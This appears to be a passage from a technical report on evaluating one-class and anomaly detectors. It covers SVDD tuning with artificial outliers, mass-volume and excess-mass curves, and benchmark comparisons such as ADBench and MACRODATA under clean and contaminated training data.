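Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, used such counts to choose the bandwidth and ν for SVDD. They looked for the settings that minimise

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\text{support vectors}}{\text{training examples}}+\frac12\cdot\frac{\text{artificial points accepted}}{\text{artificial points}}$$

The first term is the fraction of support vectors, which is used as an estimate of the false rejection rate and is, on average, an upper bound on it. The second term is the volume of the accepted region divided by the volume of the space in which the points were scattered.

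One experiment tested the method on a banana-shaped cloud of points in the plane, with one stray point far from the rest. Using 1,000 artificial outliers, the program found a boundary that followed the shape of the banana and left some of the training points outside.

"Support Vector Data Description" (2004) tested different kernel widths on 50 training points from a banana-shaped distribution, in two and in five dimensions. A wider kernel rejected fewer positives but accepted more outliers. Fifty points are much sparser in five dimensions. If they were placed uniformly at random, a point's nearest neighbour would typically be about 0.07 away in a unit square and at least 0.3 away in a five-dimensional unit cube. A kernel wide enough to connect the examples in five dimensions therefore also reaches farther beyond them.

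### Why the count fails in high dimensions

Suppose the accepted region is a ball, and we scatter 100,000 points evenly over the smallest cube that contains it. In two dimensions, about 78,500 points land in the ball. In ten dimensions about 250 do, which is enough to estimate the volume to within about 6%. In 20 dimensions the ball fills only 1/40,000,000 of the cube, so probably none of the points would land in it.

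A count of zero is weak evidence that the region is tight. If the detector accepts none of 100,000 points, we can be 95% confident that its region fills less than about 0.003% of the cube. In 20 dimensions, a region 1,200 times as large as the ball would still meet that limit. Goix (2016) warns in *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?* that people who test detectors against uniform outliers often use too few of them, which makes the results look too good.

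Tax and Duin therefore scattered their points over a ball around the examples instead of a box. They drew points from a Gaussian and rescaled their distances from the center so that the points filled the ball evenly. This helps, but a region with a radius 10% smaller than the ball's still fills only 28% of it in 12 dimensions, 2.5% in 35, and about one twenty-millionth in 160.

Their experiments with image textures show the effect. They trained SVDD on 400 patches of one texture, tuned it with 100,000 artificial outliers, and tested it on patches of another texture. The number of features is the number of dimensions they kept after compressing each patch's 256 pixels.

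| Features | Artificial points fill | Positives rejected | Artificial points accepted | Real outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | Ball | 4.9% | 0.0% | 42% |
| 35 | Ball | 3.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
| 12 | Ball | 6.5% | 5.0% | 16% |
| 12 | Box | 1.6% | 0.01% | 51% |

With 160 features, almost no artificial point fell inside even a very loose boundary, so the artificial points gave no reason to tighten it. The program selected a very wide kernel, which effectively made the boundary a ball. The same thing happened with 12 features and a box. With 35 features, another setting accepted only 2% of the real outliers and rejected 15% of the positives, so the features contained the necessary information. But identifying that setting required real outliers.

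Tax and Duin concluded that the method is feasible up to about 30 dimensions. They also applied it to handwritten threes, after compressing the images from 1,024 pixels to about 30 features. The detector rejected 24 of 200 new threes (12%), close to the 11% predicted from the share of support vectors. One rejected image was a "13" that someone had failed to split into two digits. The experiment included no other digits, so it could not measure the rate of false acceptance.

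### Plotting volume against coverage

Tax and Duin also compared SVDD with a density estimate from a mixture of Gaussians. On the texture in the table, with 12 features, the mixture accepted 30% of the artificial points and SVDD accepted 5%. But the mixture also rejected fewer positives, 0.5% compared with 6.5% for SVDD. A method can always shrink its region by rejecting more positives, so these results don't settle which method is tighter.

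A fair comparison needs the same coverage for both detectors. The mass–volume curve, which Clémençon and Jakubowicz proposed in 2013, makes the comparison at every coverage. Let s(x) be a detector's score, with higher scores for more ordinary items, and let t_α be the threshold at which it accepts a share α of positives. The curve is

$$MV(\alpha)=\mu\{x: s(x)\ge t_\alpha\}$$

where μ is ordinary volume. A lower curve is better. Clémençon and Thomas (2017), in *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, show that the lowest possible curve belongs to the true density and to any score that ranks items in the same order. They assume that the density is bounded and has no flat stretches.

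We can draw the curve for two screwdriver detectors. One uses the kernel density estimate with a bandwidth of 1 cm. The other scores each length by its distance from 15.5 cm, so it always accepts a single interval.

| Coverage | Length accepted by kernel density | Length accepted by single interval |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 6 cm | 10.9 cm |
| 88% | 8 cm | 12.1 cm |
| 94% | 9.6 cm | 13.0 cm |

The kernel detector is tighter at every coverage listed. The comparison is a bit unfair, though, because the coverages come from the same density estimate that the kernel detector uses. A fair comparison would measure coverage on new screwdrivers.

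Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon (2015), in *On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves*, proposed a related curve. For each price t per unit of volume, it gives the highest excess mass that any threshold on the detector's score can achieve:

$$EM(t)=\max_u\,\big[P(s(X)\ge u)-t\,\mu\{x:s(x)\ge u\}\big]$$

Here a higher curve is better. At the earlier penalty of 0.05 per centimetre, the kernel detector scored 0.48 and the single interval 0.29. At 0.01 per centimetre, they score 0.86 and 0.84. When the penalty on volume is small, both detectors can accept nearly every possible screwdriver, and including the gap lowers the single interval's score very little. So the ranking can depend on which part of the curve one looks at.

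Both curves can use uniform anomalies in place of real ones. If we divide the mass–volume curve by the volume of the box and average it over all coverages, we get one minus the AUC against artificial anomalies spread evenly over the box. The curves therefore give an AUC-like measure of volume, and they have the same difficulties with dimension.

### Which detectors are tightest?

Goix compared one-class support vector machines, isolation forests and the local outlier factor on 12 data sets with labelled anomalies, training each detector on normal items only. For data with many features, Goix drew five features at random, trained and scored each detector on those, and averaged the results over 50 draws. This makes the volume of the accepted region measurable, but the method can't detect a loose boundary that shows up only in combinations of more than five features.

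Comparing three detectors on each data set gives 36 pairs. The detector with the better excess-mass score also had the higher AUC in 28 pairs (78%), and the detector with the better mass–volume score had the higher AUC in 27 (75%). Guessing would be right for about half the pairs. The one-class support vector machine had the lowest mass–volume score on five data sets, the isolation forest on four and the local outlier factor on three, so no method was consistently the tightest.

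Two of the data sets show how far volume and AUC can diverge. On measurements from a space shuttle, the local outlier factor and the one-class support vector machine had nearly equal AUCs (0.999 and 0.992), but their areas under the mass–volume curve were about 2,000,000 and 20. On satellite images of trees, where the diseased trees were the anomalies, the support vector machine again had the lowest volume score, but its AUC was 0.33, worse than chance. Goix suggests that the diseased trees may form a cluster close to the healthy ones.

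Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, ran a larger comparison on data sets made from 36 public collections. They set each detector's threshold to reject 5% of normal items and estimated the volume it accepted using 100,000 scattered points. They repeated this on versions of the data reduced to two dimensions, where the volume estimates are much more reliable. The table gives each detector's average rank, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

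| Detector | Volume, all features | Volume, two dimensions | AUC, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1.65 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| One-class support vector machine | 1.53 | 2.01 | 2.09 |
| Local outlier factor | 3.19 | 2.95 | 2.81 |
| Isolation forest | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.55 |

Nearest neighbours and the support vector machine were clearly tighter than the other two. The support vector machine had ν set to 0.5 and its threshold moved afterwards, which is close to the procedure that Vert and Vert's theorem supports. The poor result for isolation forests fits the false normal regions described in the previous section. It probably understates the problem, because Škvára and colleagues scattered their points only within the range of the data and so missed the parts of a forest's infinite channels that lie outside it.

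The average ranks are similar for volume and AUC, but the two measures agree less on individual data sets. Škvára and colleagues ranked all the detectors and settings by each measure and found an average Kendall correlation of 0.42 between the two rankings. About 71% of pairs were therefore in the same order under both measures, which is close to Goix's figures.

### When the positives are sampled unevenly

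All these volumes depend on coverage, and measuring coverage requires positives from the right distribution. In machine monitoring, the recorded positives often don't come from that distribution. An engineer may record a pump for days at its usual speed and only briefly at others, although customers will run it at all of them.

Tax and Duin's 2004 paper compared support vector data description (SVDD) with density methods on recordings of a water pump at several speeds and loads, each described by 64 numbers from its frequency spectrum. The training recordings came from a healthy pump and covered its operating settings unevenly. Recordings of a damaged pump served as the anomalies. Kernel density estimation sometimes failed in 64 dimensions. Tax and Duin concluded that density methods suffer from uneven sampling while SVDD can still tell members from outliers, but that density methods are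 preferable when examples are plentiful.

A simplified pump shows why SVDD can be more robust. Suppose the pump has k settings, recordings at the same setting are nearly identical, and different settings are far apart compared with the bandwidth. The similarity is then 1 within a setting and 0 between settings, so SVDD's dual problem reduces to minimising

$$\sum_{g=1}^k A_g^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad A_g\le\frac{s_g}{\nu},\ \ \sum_g A_g=1$$

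where A_g is the total weight on setting g and s_g is that setting's share of the training examples. If every s_g is at least ν/k, the best solution gives each setting a weight of 1/k. All settings then get the same score and SVDD accepts them all, however unevenly the engineer sampled them. A kernel density estimate instead scores each setting in proportion to its share.

With ten pump settings and ν = 0.1, SVDD keeps any setting that makes up at least 1% of the training examples. If the least common setting makes up 2%, SVDD keeps it, but a density threshold that rejects 10% of the training data discards it first. If a customer then runs the pump at that setting a tenth of the time, the density detector raises false alarms at least a tenth of the time.

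This robustness is a disadvantage when the data are contaminated, because SVDD would keep the 2% even if they were recordings of a faulty pump that someone had labelled as healthy. Positive examples alone aren't enough to distinguish a neglected setting from a labelling mistake. SVDD also doesn't help with settings the engineer never recorded, unless they lie between recorded ones and the kernel is wide enough to fill the gap.

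The advantage also depends on a small ν. At ν = 1, SVDD's score is a kernel density estimate, so it underweights rare settings in the same way. The need for a small ν conflicts with the advice to use a fairly large ν and then move the threshold. That advice assumes that the examples are independent draws from the right distribution.

### Choosing the bandwidth and threshold

A user with only positives can fix the coverage on examples left out of training, then pick the bandwidth that gives the smallest region. We can do this for the six screwdrivers. Leave each one out in turn, estimate its density from the other five, and set the threshold to the lowest of these six values. Applying that threshold to the density estimate from all six gives these regions:

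| Bandwidth | Accepted lengths | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cm | 9.0–14.0 and 19.0–22.0 cm | 8.0 cm |
| 1 cm | 9.0–14.0 and 19.0–22.0 cm | 8.1 cm |
| 2 cm | 7.9–15.2 and 18.2–22.8 cm | 11.9 cm |
| 5 cm | 5.6–23.2 cm | 17.6 cm |

With a bandwidth of 0.1 cm, the one-class support vector machine accepted almost nothing except the six lengths themselves. Here the same bandwidth gives a sensible region with a margin around the examples, because the threshold has to be low enough to accept screwdrivers left out of the estimate. This keeps the region from shrinking to a list of the examples. The wide kernels now look clearly worse, since they need a very low threshold to accept the left-out screwdriver of 21 cm. Measuring volume as well keeps the region from growing without limit.

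Someone who tries many bandwidths and keeps the smallest region will tend to pick one that did well on the left-out examples by chance. An unbiased estimate of coverage therefore requires another set of positive examples. Six examples are too few for any of this, and volumes are hard to estimate in high dimensions.

Škvára and colleagues tested how well volume works for choosing a detector when the available anomalies are unlike later ones. They selected detectors and settings either by volume or by AUC on one class of anomalies, then tested them on other classes. In two dimensions, at a false rejection rate of 5%, selecting by volume lost an average of 4.0% of the best achievable detection rate, and selecting by AUC lost 5.3%. With all features, selecting by volume lost 11.6% and selecting by AUC lost 4.8%. They attribute volume's poor result with all features to the difficulty of estimating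 volume in high dimensions. Their estimates were also unstable when the normal data were contaminated.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*. They chose among 297 combinations of detectors and settings for each of 39 data sets, with anomalies mixed into the training data. Choosing by the mass–volume or excess-mass score was not significantly better than choosing at random, and significantly worse than using an isolation forest with random settings.

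It isn't clear how much this counts against volume. Ma and colleagues describe the volume in both scores as the length of a range of detector outputs, rather than the size of a region of possible items. If a detector's outputs are all positive, squaring them would change that length without changing which items the detector accepts. Their result is still a reason for caution about Goix's conclusion, based on only three detectors, that labels are almost unnecessary. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026), a paper on detecting faulty machines by their sound, still describes choosing detectors without labels as an open problem.

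### Negatives that are not uniform

A tight region can still accept almost every real negative. In another of Tax and Duin's texture experiments, the tuned detector rejected 8% of positives and accepted 10% of the artificial outliers, but it accepted 99% of the real ones. The target texture consisted of long straws and the other texture of shorter ones, and the short-straw patches formed a dense cluster inside the long-straw region. The mixture of Gaussians did no better. Shrinking the region would not have helped much without also rejecting many positives, so the remedy was to use different features.

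Škvára and colleagues give an example in which volume does help. They trained a one-class support vector machine on one class of fetal heart recordings, once with a wide kernel and once with a narrow one, and tested it on two other classes. Each volume is the share of the box around the data that the classifier accepts when its false rejection rate is 5%.

| Kernel | Volume accepted | AUC, class 5 as anomalies | AUC, class 8 as anomalies |
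|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 90% | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Narrow | 9% | 0.74 | 0.99 |

Someone who could test only on class 5 would choose the wide kernel and then miss nearly everything in class 8. Choosing the kernel by volume avoids this but gives a lower AUC on class 5. For a conservative concept, the lower AUC is worth accepting because the user doesn't know which anomalies will turn up.

Even a tiny accepted region gives little protection against a system that searches for accepted items. If a detector accepts one artificial point in a million, a system that can test a million designs is likely to find an accepted one by random search alone.

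The box can also leave out dangerous cases. Suppose the data contain only good burritos, all free of botulinum toxin, and the program scatters artificial points between the smallest and largest value of each measurement. Both limits for the toxin are zero, so every artificial burrito is free of it too. The count would be the same for a detector that rejects any trace of toxin and for one that ignores toxin. To tell them apart, someone has to extend the box to include poisoned burritos, which requires thinking of the toxin, or at least of testing values that no example has.

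## Benchmark comparisons on real data

Volume estimates need no real anomalies, but they become unreliable when items have many features. Most researchers instead test detectors on real data with labelled anomalies. These tests are useful for choosing a detector to find odd rows in an ordinary table, although the best detector depends heavily on whether the training data contain anomalies. They are much weaker evidence that a detector's accepted region is tight.

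### Where the anomalies come from

Some data sets contain natural anomalies. One lists 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. Such data sets are scarce, so benchmark builders usually take an ordinary classification data set, choose one or more classes as normal, and relabel the rest as anomalies. They may also discard most of the anomalies to make them rare.

The choice of classes can matter more than the choice of detector. ADBench, the most widely used benchmark, includes three versions of one satellite dataset, each with different types of ground as the anomalies. The dataset has 36 measurements for each patch of ground. The table shows AUCs from *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026).

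| Version | Share of anomalies | Isolation forest | One-class support vector machine | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat | 20.7% | 0.472 | 0.424 | 0.547 |
| Satellite | 31.6% | 0.695 | 0.664 | 0.542 |
| Satimage-2 | 1.2% | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.536 |

Two of the detectors go from worse than chance to nearly perfect, while the third is barely better than chance every time.

Another option is to make artificial anomalies. Marszałek, Kuśmierczyk and Śmieja (2026), in *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown*, use three recipes based on ADBench's. The members come from several Gaussian clusters. Local anomalies come from the same clusters with each covariance multiplied by five. Cluster anomalies come from clusters with the same shapes but with each centre multiplied by five. Global anomalies come from a uniform distribution over a box slightly larger than the range of the members.

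These recipes can produce very easy tests. Suppose the data form one round cluster and the detector scores items by distance from its centre. The AUC for the local anomalies is 0.73 with one feature but above 0.999 with 20, because the recipe widens the spread in every feature at once and each feature adds evidence. A real anomaly that differs in only one feature would be much harder to find.

### AUC and average precision

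Most comparisons report the AUC, and some report average precision. To calculate average precision, researchers rank the items from strangest to most ordinary. At each anomaly in the ranking, they calculate what share of the items so far are anomalies, and then they average these shares.

Suppose a test set has 100 screwdrivers and three pencils, and the pencils rank first, second and fifth in strangeness. The shares of pencils among the items ranked down to each pencil are 1, 1 and 3/5, so the average precision is 0.87. Two of the 100 screwdrivers rank as stranger than the third pencil, so the AUC is 0.993. If there are 10,000 screwdrivers and 2% of them still rank as stranger than the third pencil, the AUC stays at 0.993, but the third pencil drops to 203rd and the average precision falls to 0.67. Average precision therefore reflects how many false alarms a user would have to check, but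 it can't be compared between data sets with different shares of anomalies.

### From ten data sets to thousands

In 2016, Goldstein and Uchida compared 19 detectors on ten data sets. The same year, Campos and colleagues published a study based on 23 source data sets, some of which they made into several versions. In 2022, Han, Hu and colleagues published ADBench, which used 57 data sets, many of them from earlier collections. They found that no unsupervised detector was significantly better than all the others.

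Klüttermann, Katzke and Müller (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* with 20 detectors on 121 data sets, which include several versions of some ADBench sources. The lack of a clear winner is partly due to sample size. Diop compared 17 detectors on ADBench's 47 tables, using a test that requires two detectors' average ranks to differ by at least 3.60 places to be significantly different. With 14 detectors and 2,446 data sets, the same test requires a difference of only about 0.4.

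Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) assembled a collection of that size in *MACRODATA*, starting from 627 million tables gathered from the web. For one part of it, they looked for tables in which exactly one label meant something like "fraud", "failure" or "defect". They discarded tables in which a classifier trained with labels could not separate the anomalies with an AUC of at least 0.6, then inspected the remaining 2,907 by hand. Only 1,300 of these really concerned anomalies, and removing duplicates left 790.

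A second part has 856 classification data sets, most relabelled so that the largest class is normal. The third part has 800 artificial data sets. Some of the artificial anomalies have no extreme values and only break the usual relationships between features, like a long handle on a short shaft.

### When the training data contain anomalies

In September 2026, Diop published a comparison of classical detectors with their default settings. Each detector learned from a whole table, including its anomalies, and then scored the same rows.

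| Detector | Mean AUC | Average rank among 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.762 | 6.04 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.730 | 8.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.729 | 7.54 |
| Kernel density | 0.708 | 8.69 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.658 | 10.11 |

WAND, the new detector Diop proposed, came first with a mean AUC of 0.777 and an average rank of 5.64. Because Diop proposed it, its lead calls for more caution than the order of the other methods, in which Diop had no obvious stake.

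The mean AUCs are not quite comparable, because those for the slower methods exclude the largest tables. Diop lists results for the one-class support vector machine on only 27 of the 47 tables. On those 27, the isolation forest averages 0.758 and the local outlier factor 0.675. The missing tables also help to explain why the support vector machine has a slightly higher mean AUC than nearest neighbours but a worse average rank. Of the five detectors in the table, only the isolation forest and the local outlier factor differ in average rank by more than 3.60 places, so the order of the others is uncertain.

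Neighbour-based methods may do poorly here because, as Gu and colleagues' condition implies, similar anomalies can look ordinary when they outnumber the k neighbours the detector uses. A table with ADBench's median size (5,393 rows) and median share of anomalies (5%) has about 270 anomalies, far more than a k of five or 20. Each tree in an isolation forest is usually built from a sample that includes only about 13 of them.

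The anomalies in many of these tables are anomalies only in a loose sense. In one collection of emails, spam makes up 39.9% of the rows. A detector trained on such a table without labels has no way to determine that the smaller group is the one to reject.

### When the examples are clean

A conservative concept normally starts from examples that somebody has checked, so tests with clean training data are more relevant to it. Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja (2026), in *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data*, ran the same detectors on ADBench's 47 tables, first with only normal rows for training and then with anomalies mixed in. The mean AUC of nearest neighbours fell from 0.871 to 0.700. The AUC of a mixture of Gaussians, which estimates the density as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, fell further, from 0.879 to 0.659. The isolation forest ranked in the middle with clean data and among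 the best with contaminated data.

Their results with clean data can be set beside Diop's with contaminated data:

| Detector | Mean AUC, clean | Mean AUC, contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.871 | 0.729 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.830 | 0.658 |
| Kernel density | 0.823 | 0.708 |
| Isolation forest | 0.801 | 0.762 |

The isolation forest moves from last place to first, and the local outlier factor drops from second place to last. The two columns come from different experiments, so the exact size of each fall means little, but the first experiment alone confirms that contamination changes the ranking.

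Klüttermann and colleagues also trained on clean data, and nearest neighbours and the local outlier factor had the best average results of the 20 detectors. This agrees with Sternby and colleagues' warning that isolation forests are poorly suited to learning from normal examples alone. Someone who knows only that isolation forests lead the benchmarks could easily choose the wrong method for clean data.

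Marszałek, Kuśmierczyk and Śmieja raised the share of anomalies in the training data from 0% to 20% in five-point steps, using up to 38 ADBench tables. Every method got worse, and isolation forests and nearest neighbours declined smoothly. But the higher levels included only tables with enough anomalies. Their list of data sets has all 38 tables at 0%, 22 at 5%, and 11 at 20%. Some of the decline may therefore come from the change of tables, which makes it harder to say how much contamination is too much.

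In the same experiments, the program enlarged any table with fewer than 1,000 rows by repeating some of its rows. This affected 12 of the 38 tables, including one on hepatitis patients with only 80 rows. If the program copies rows before splitting the data into training and test sets, many test rows are exact copies of training rows. A nearest-neighbour detector then gives them a distance of zero, which makes it look better at recognising new members than it is.

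### Classical detectors and pretrained models

Since 2025, these comparisons have included neural networks pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables. Such a model takes the examples in a new table as input and scores new rows without further training or tuning. Ding and colleagues compared three of these models with classical and other neural detectors on all 2,446 data sets, using clean training examples. They ranked the 14 methods by average precision. For classical methods, the ranks are averages over many settings. A detector's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other methods that it won.

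| Detector | Type | Average rank | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | Pretrained | 4.84 | 69% |
| Ensemble of Gaussian mixtures | Classical | 4.88 | 68% |
| TabPFN-OD | Pretrained | 5.22 | 66% |
| Local outlier factor | Classical | 6.20 | 58% |
| FoMo-0D | Pretrained | 6.20 | 59% |
| Nearest neighbours | Classical | 6.68 | 55% |
| One-class support vector machine | Classical | 8.15 | 44% |
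| Isolation forest | Classical | 9.56 | 34% |

OutFormer comes from the same research group as the benchmark. According to Ding and colleagues, it is significantly better than every other method, but its lead over the ensemble of Gaussian mixtures is tiny. That ensemble estimates the density, so on ordinary tables a good density estimate is much slower than a model with tens of millions of parameters but still about as effective. The comparison did not include kernel density estimation.

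The order of the older methods mostly agrees with the clean results on ADBench, with the isolation forest well behind both neighbour-based methods. However, each method's rank typically varied by three or four places from one data set to the next, so a user with only one data set can't assume that the local outlier factor will beat the isolation forest.

On ADBench with clean data, the margins were also small. The best pretrained model in Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja's comparison had a mean AUC of 0.892, only 0.02 above nearest neighbours. Pretraining helped more with contaminated data, but only when the artificial tables used for pretraining were contaminated too. With contaminated data, the mean AUC of the TACTIC model trained on clean tables fell from 0.887 to 0.707, while that of the version trained on contaminated tables fell from 0.850 to 0.787, the highest of any method compared.

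No theorem limits the volume that these pretrained models accept. Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja warn that a density model trained only on exact samples may give arbitrary scores to points just outside the data. When training their own model, ICED, they altered about a tenth of the values in some of the artificial items to prevent this. This may help with small deviations, but it doesn't guarantee sensible scores for every strange item a system might build.

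### How settings affect the order

Default settings make a comparison easy to repeat, and they are realistic, since a user without labelled anomalies can't tune a detector by its AUC. But a default may suit one method better than another. In a comparison on ADBench's 57 data sets that Ding and colleagues cite, nearest neighbours with k = 5 had an average rank of 9.0. Averaging the method's performance over several values of k worsened its rank to 11.1.

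Diop tested WAND with the best value of one setting for each table, chosen using the labels. This raised its mean AUC from 0.777 to 0.800, a larger gain than WAND's original lead over the isolation forest.

One default bandwidth can hardly suit all of these tables, which have from 3 to 1,555 features. If the features are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, two typical rows are about 2.4 apart with 3 features and 56 apart with 1,555. A kernel with a bandwidth of 1 gives meaningful weight to neighbouring rows in a small table, but almost none to any other row in the largest. The score then depends almost entirely on the nearest example, so kernel density ranks rows in nearly the same way as the distance to the nearest neighbour.

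### Local anomalies, global anomalies and the choice of tables

A global anomaly lies far from all normal items, while a local anomaly stands out only when compared with the items around it. Goldstein and Uchida found that detectors designed for local anomalies tend to raise many false alarms on data that contain only global ones. In Diop's results, the local outlier factor had an AUC of 0.943 on a dataset of spoken vowels, compared with 0.767 for the isolation forest. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the local outlier factor had an AUC of 0.499, compared with 0.947 for the isolation forest.

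The choice of tables can decide the winner. The local outlier factor beats the isolation forest on 11 of the 27 tables with results for the one-class support vector machine. On those 11, the local outlier factor averages 0.69 and the isolation forest 0.59. On the other 16, the averages are 0.67 and 0.87. Klüttermann and colleagues report a similar effect for their new detector, DEAN, which came slightly behind nearest neighbours and the local outlier factor across all 121 data sets but ahead of every competitor on the larger half.

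Ding and colleagues argue that ADBench contains mostly global anomalies that resemble Gaussian noise, which would favour nearest neighbours. They point to a detector called DTE, which led on ADBench in 2024. It treats a new item x as an example to which someone has added Gaussian noise, and estimates how much noise it would take. If one example is much closer than the rest, at a distance r, the likelihood of a noise variance σ² is proportional to

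$$\sigma^{-d}\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where d is the number of features. This is highest at σ² = r²/d, so items farther from their nearest example seem to contain more noise. For stability, one version of DTE uses the average squared distance to the k nearest examples, and so ranks items exactly as a standard nearest-neighbour detector does.

FoMo-0D, trained on artificial anomalies made by increasing the variance of Gaussian clusters, also did well on ADBench. Ding and colleagues conclude that all these methods succeed because ADBench's anomalies are of this kind. The argument is suggestive but indirect, because a nearest-neighbour detector can also find anomalies that don't resemble Gaussian noise. Measuring how each table's anomalies differ from its members would give stronger support.

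They also complain that nearly half of ADBench's data sets have fewer than 20 features and that some are near-duplicates of each other. Some are so easy that most methods exceed an AUC of 0.9, while others are so hard that most stay below 0.6. On one table of spinal measurements, every detector in Diop's comparison scored below 0.5, which means the detectors tended to rate the labelled anomalies as more normal than the normal rows.

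Ding and colleagues removed hard datasets by requiring an AUC of at least 0.6. Such filtering makes differences between methods easier to see, but it also removes every case in which the recorded features can't reveal the anomaly, such as botulinum toxin in a photograph of a burrito. A benchmark filtered this way is likely to make detection look easier than it is in practice.

In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025), Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues argued that progress had stalled partly because benchmarks don't reflect the variety of anomalies in real applications. They recommended testing detectors in scenarios with stated goals. Testing by scenario seems more useful for conservative concepts than another overall average, because designing a safe object and finding fraudulent payments call for different tests.

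### What a high AUC leaves open

The AUC compares the scores of random anomalies and random members from the test set, so it depends only on items that can appear there. The detector could accept or reject all other possible items without changing the AUC.

In Diop's comparison, an isolation forest had an AUC of 1.000 on a dataset of musk molecules described by 166 features. But an isolation forest can accept a region of infinite volume, so one with a perfect benchmark score could still accept an absurdly large molecule.

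The AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. It equals the detection rate averaged over every false rejection rate from 0% to 100%, so half of its weight falls on thresholds that reject more than half of the members. Suppose one detector separates half of the anomalies perfectly from the members but can't distinguish the other half from them. Suppose a second detector's scores are normally distributed for both members and anomalies, but shifted up by 0.95 standard deviations for anomalies. Both have an AUC of 0.75, but at a false rejection rate of 5%, the first detects 52.5% of anomalies and the second about 24%.

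A detector can have a high AUC and still make poor decisions. In Marszałek, Kuśmierczyk and Śmieja's tests with contaminated data, TACTIC had a mean AUC of 0.806 but a mean F1 score of only 0.287. F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 when both are perfect. On artificial global anomalies, most detectors had nearly perfect AUCs, but only TACTIC also had a high F1 score. A better threshold might correct some of these mistakes, but choosing it by F1 requires labelled anomalies.

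A low AUC is in one respect more informative than a high one, because it reveals a definite failure. A detector that gives most of the test anomalies ordinary scores will accept many of them at any useful coverage. A high AUC rules out that failure only for anomalies like those in the test.

The anomalies in these benchmarks are fraudulent payments, faulty machines, unusual patches of ground and random points. Some fraudsters try to avoid detection, but nobody chose these anomalies to pass the detectors under test. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.99, with normally distributed scores of equal spread for members and anomalies. At a false rejection rate of 5%, it accepts about 5% of the anomalies. If a system tries unacceptable designs at random, and the detector accepts them at the same rate, the system has a better than even chance of getting one accepted within 14 attempts and a 99% chance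 within 90. It will probably need fewer if it can see the scores and improve its designs. Testing how well detectors withstand this kind of search would require anomalies found by searching against each detector separately, and neither ADBench nor Ding and colleagues' collection includes any.
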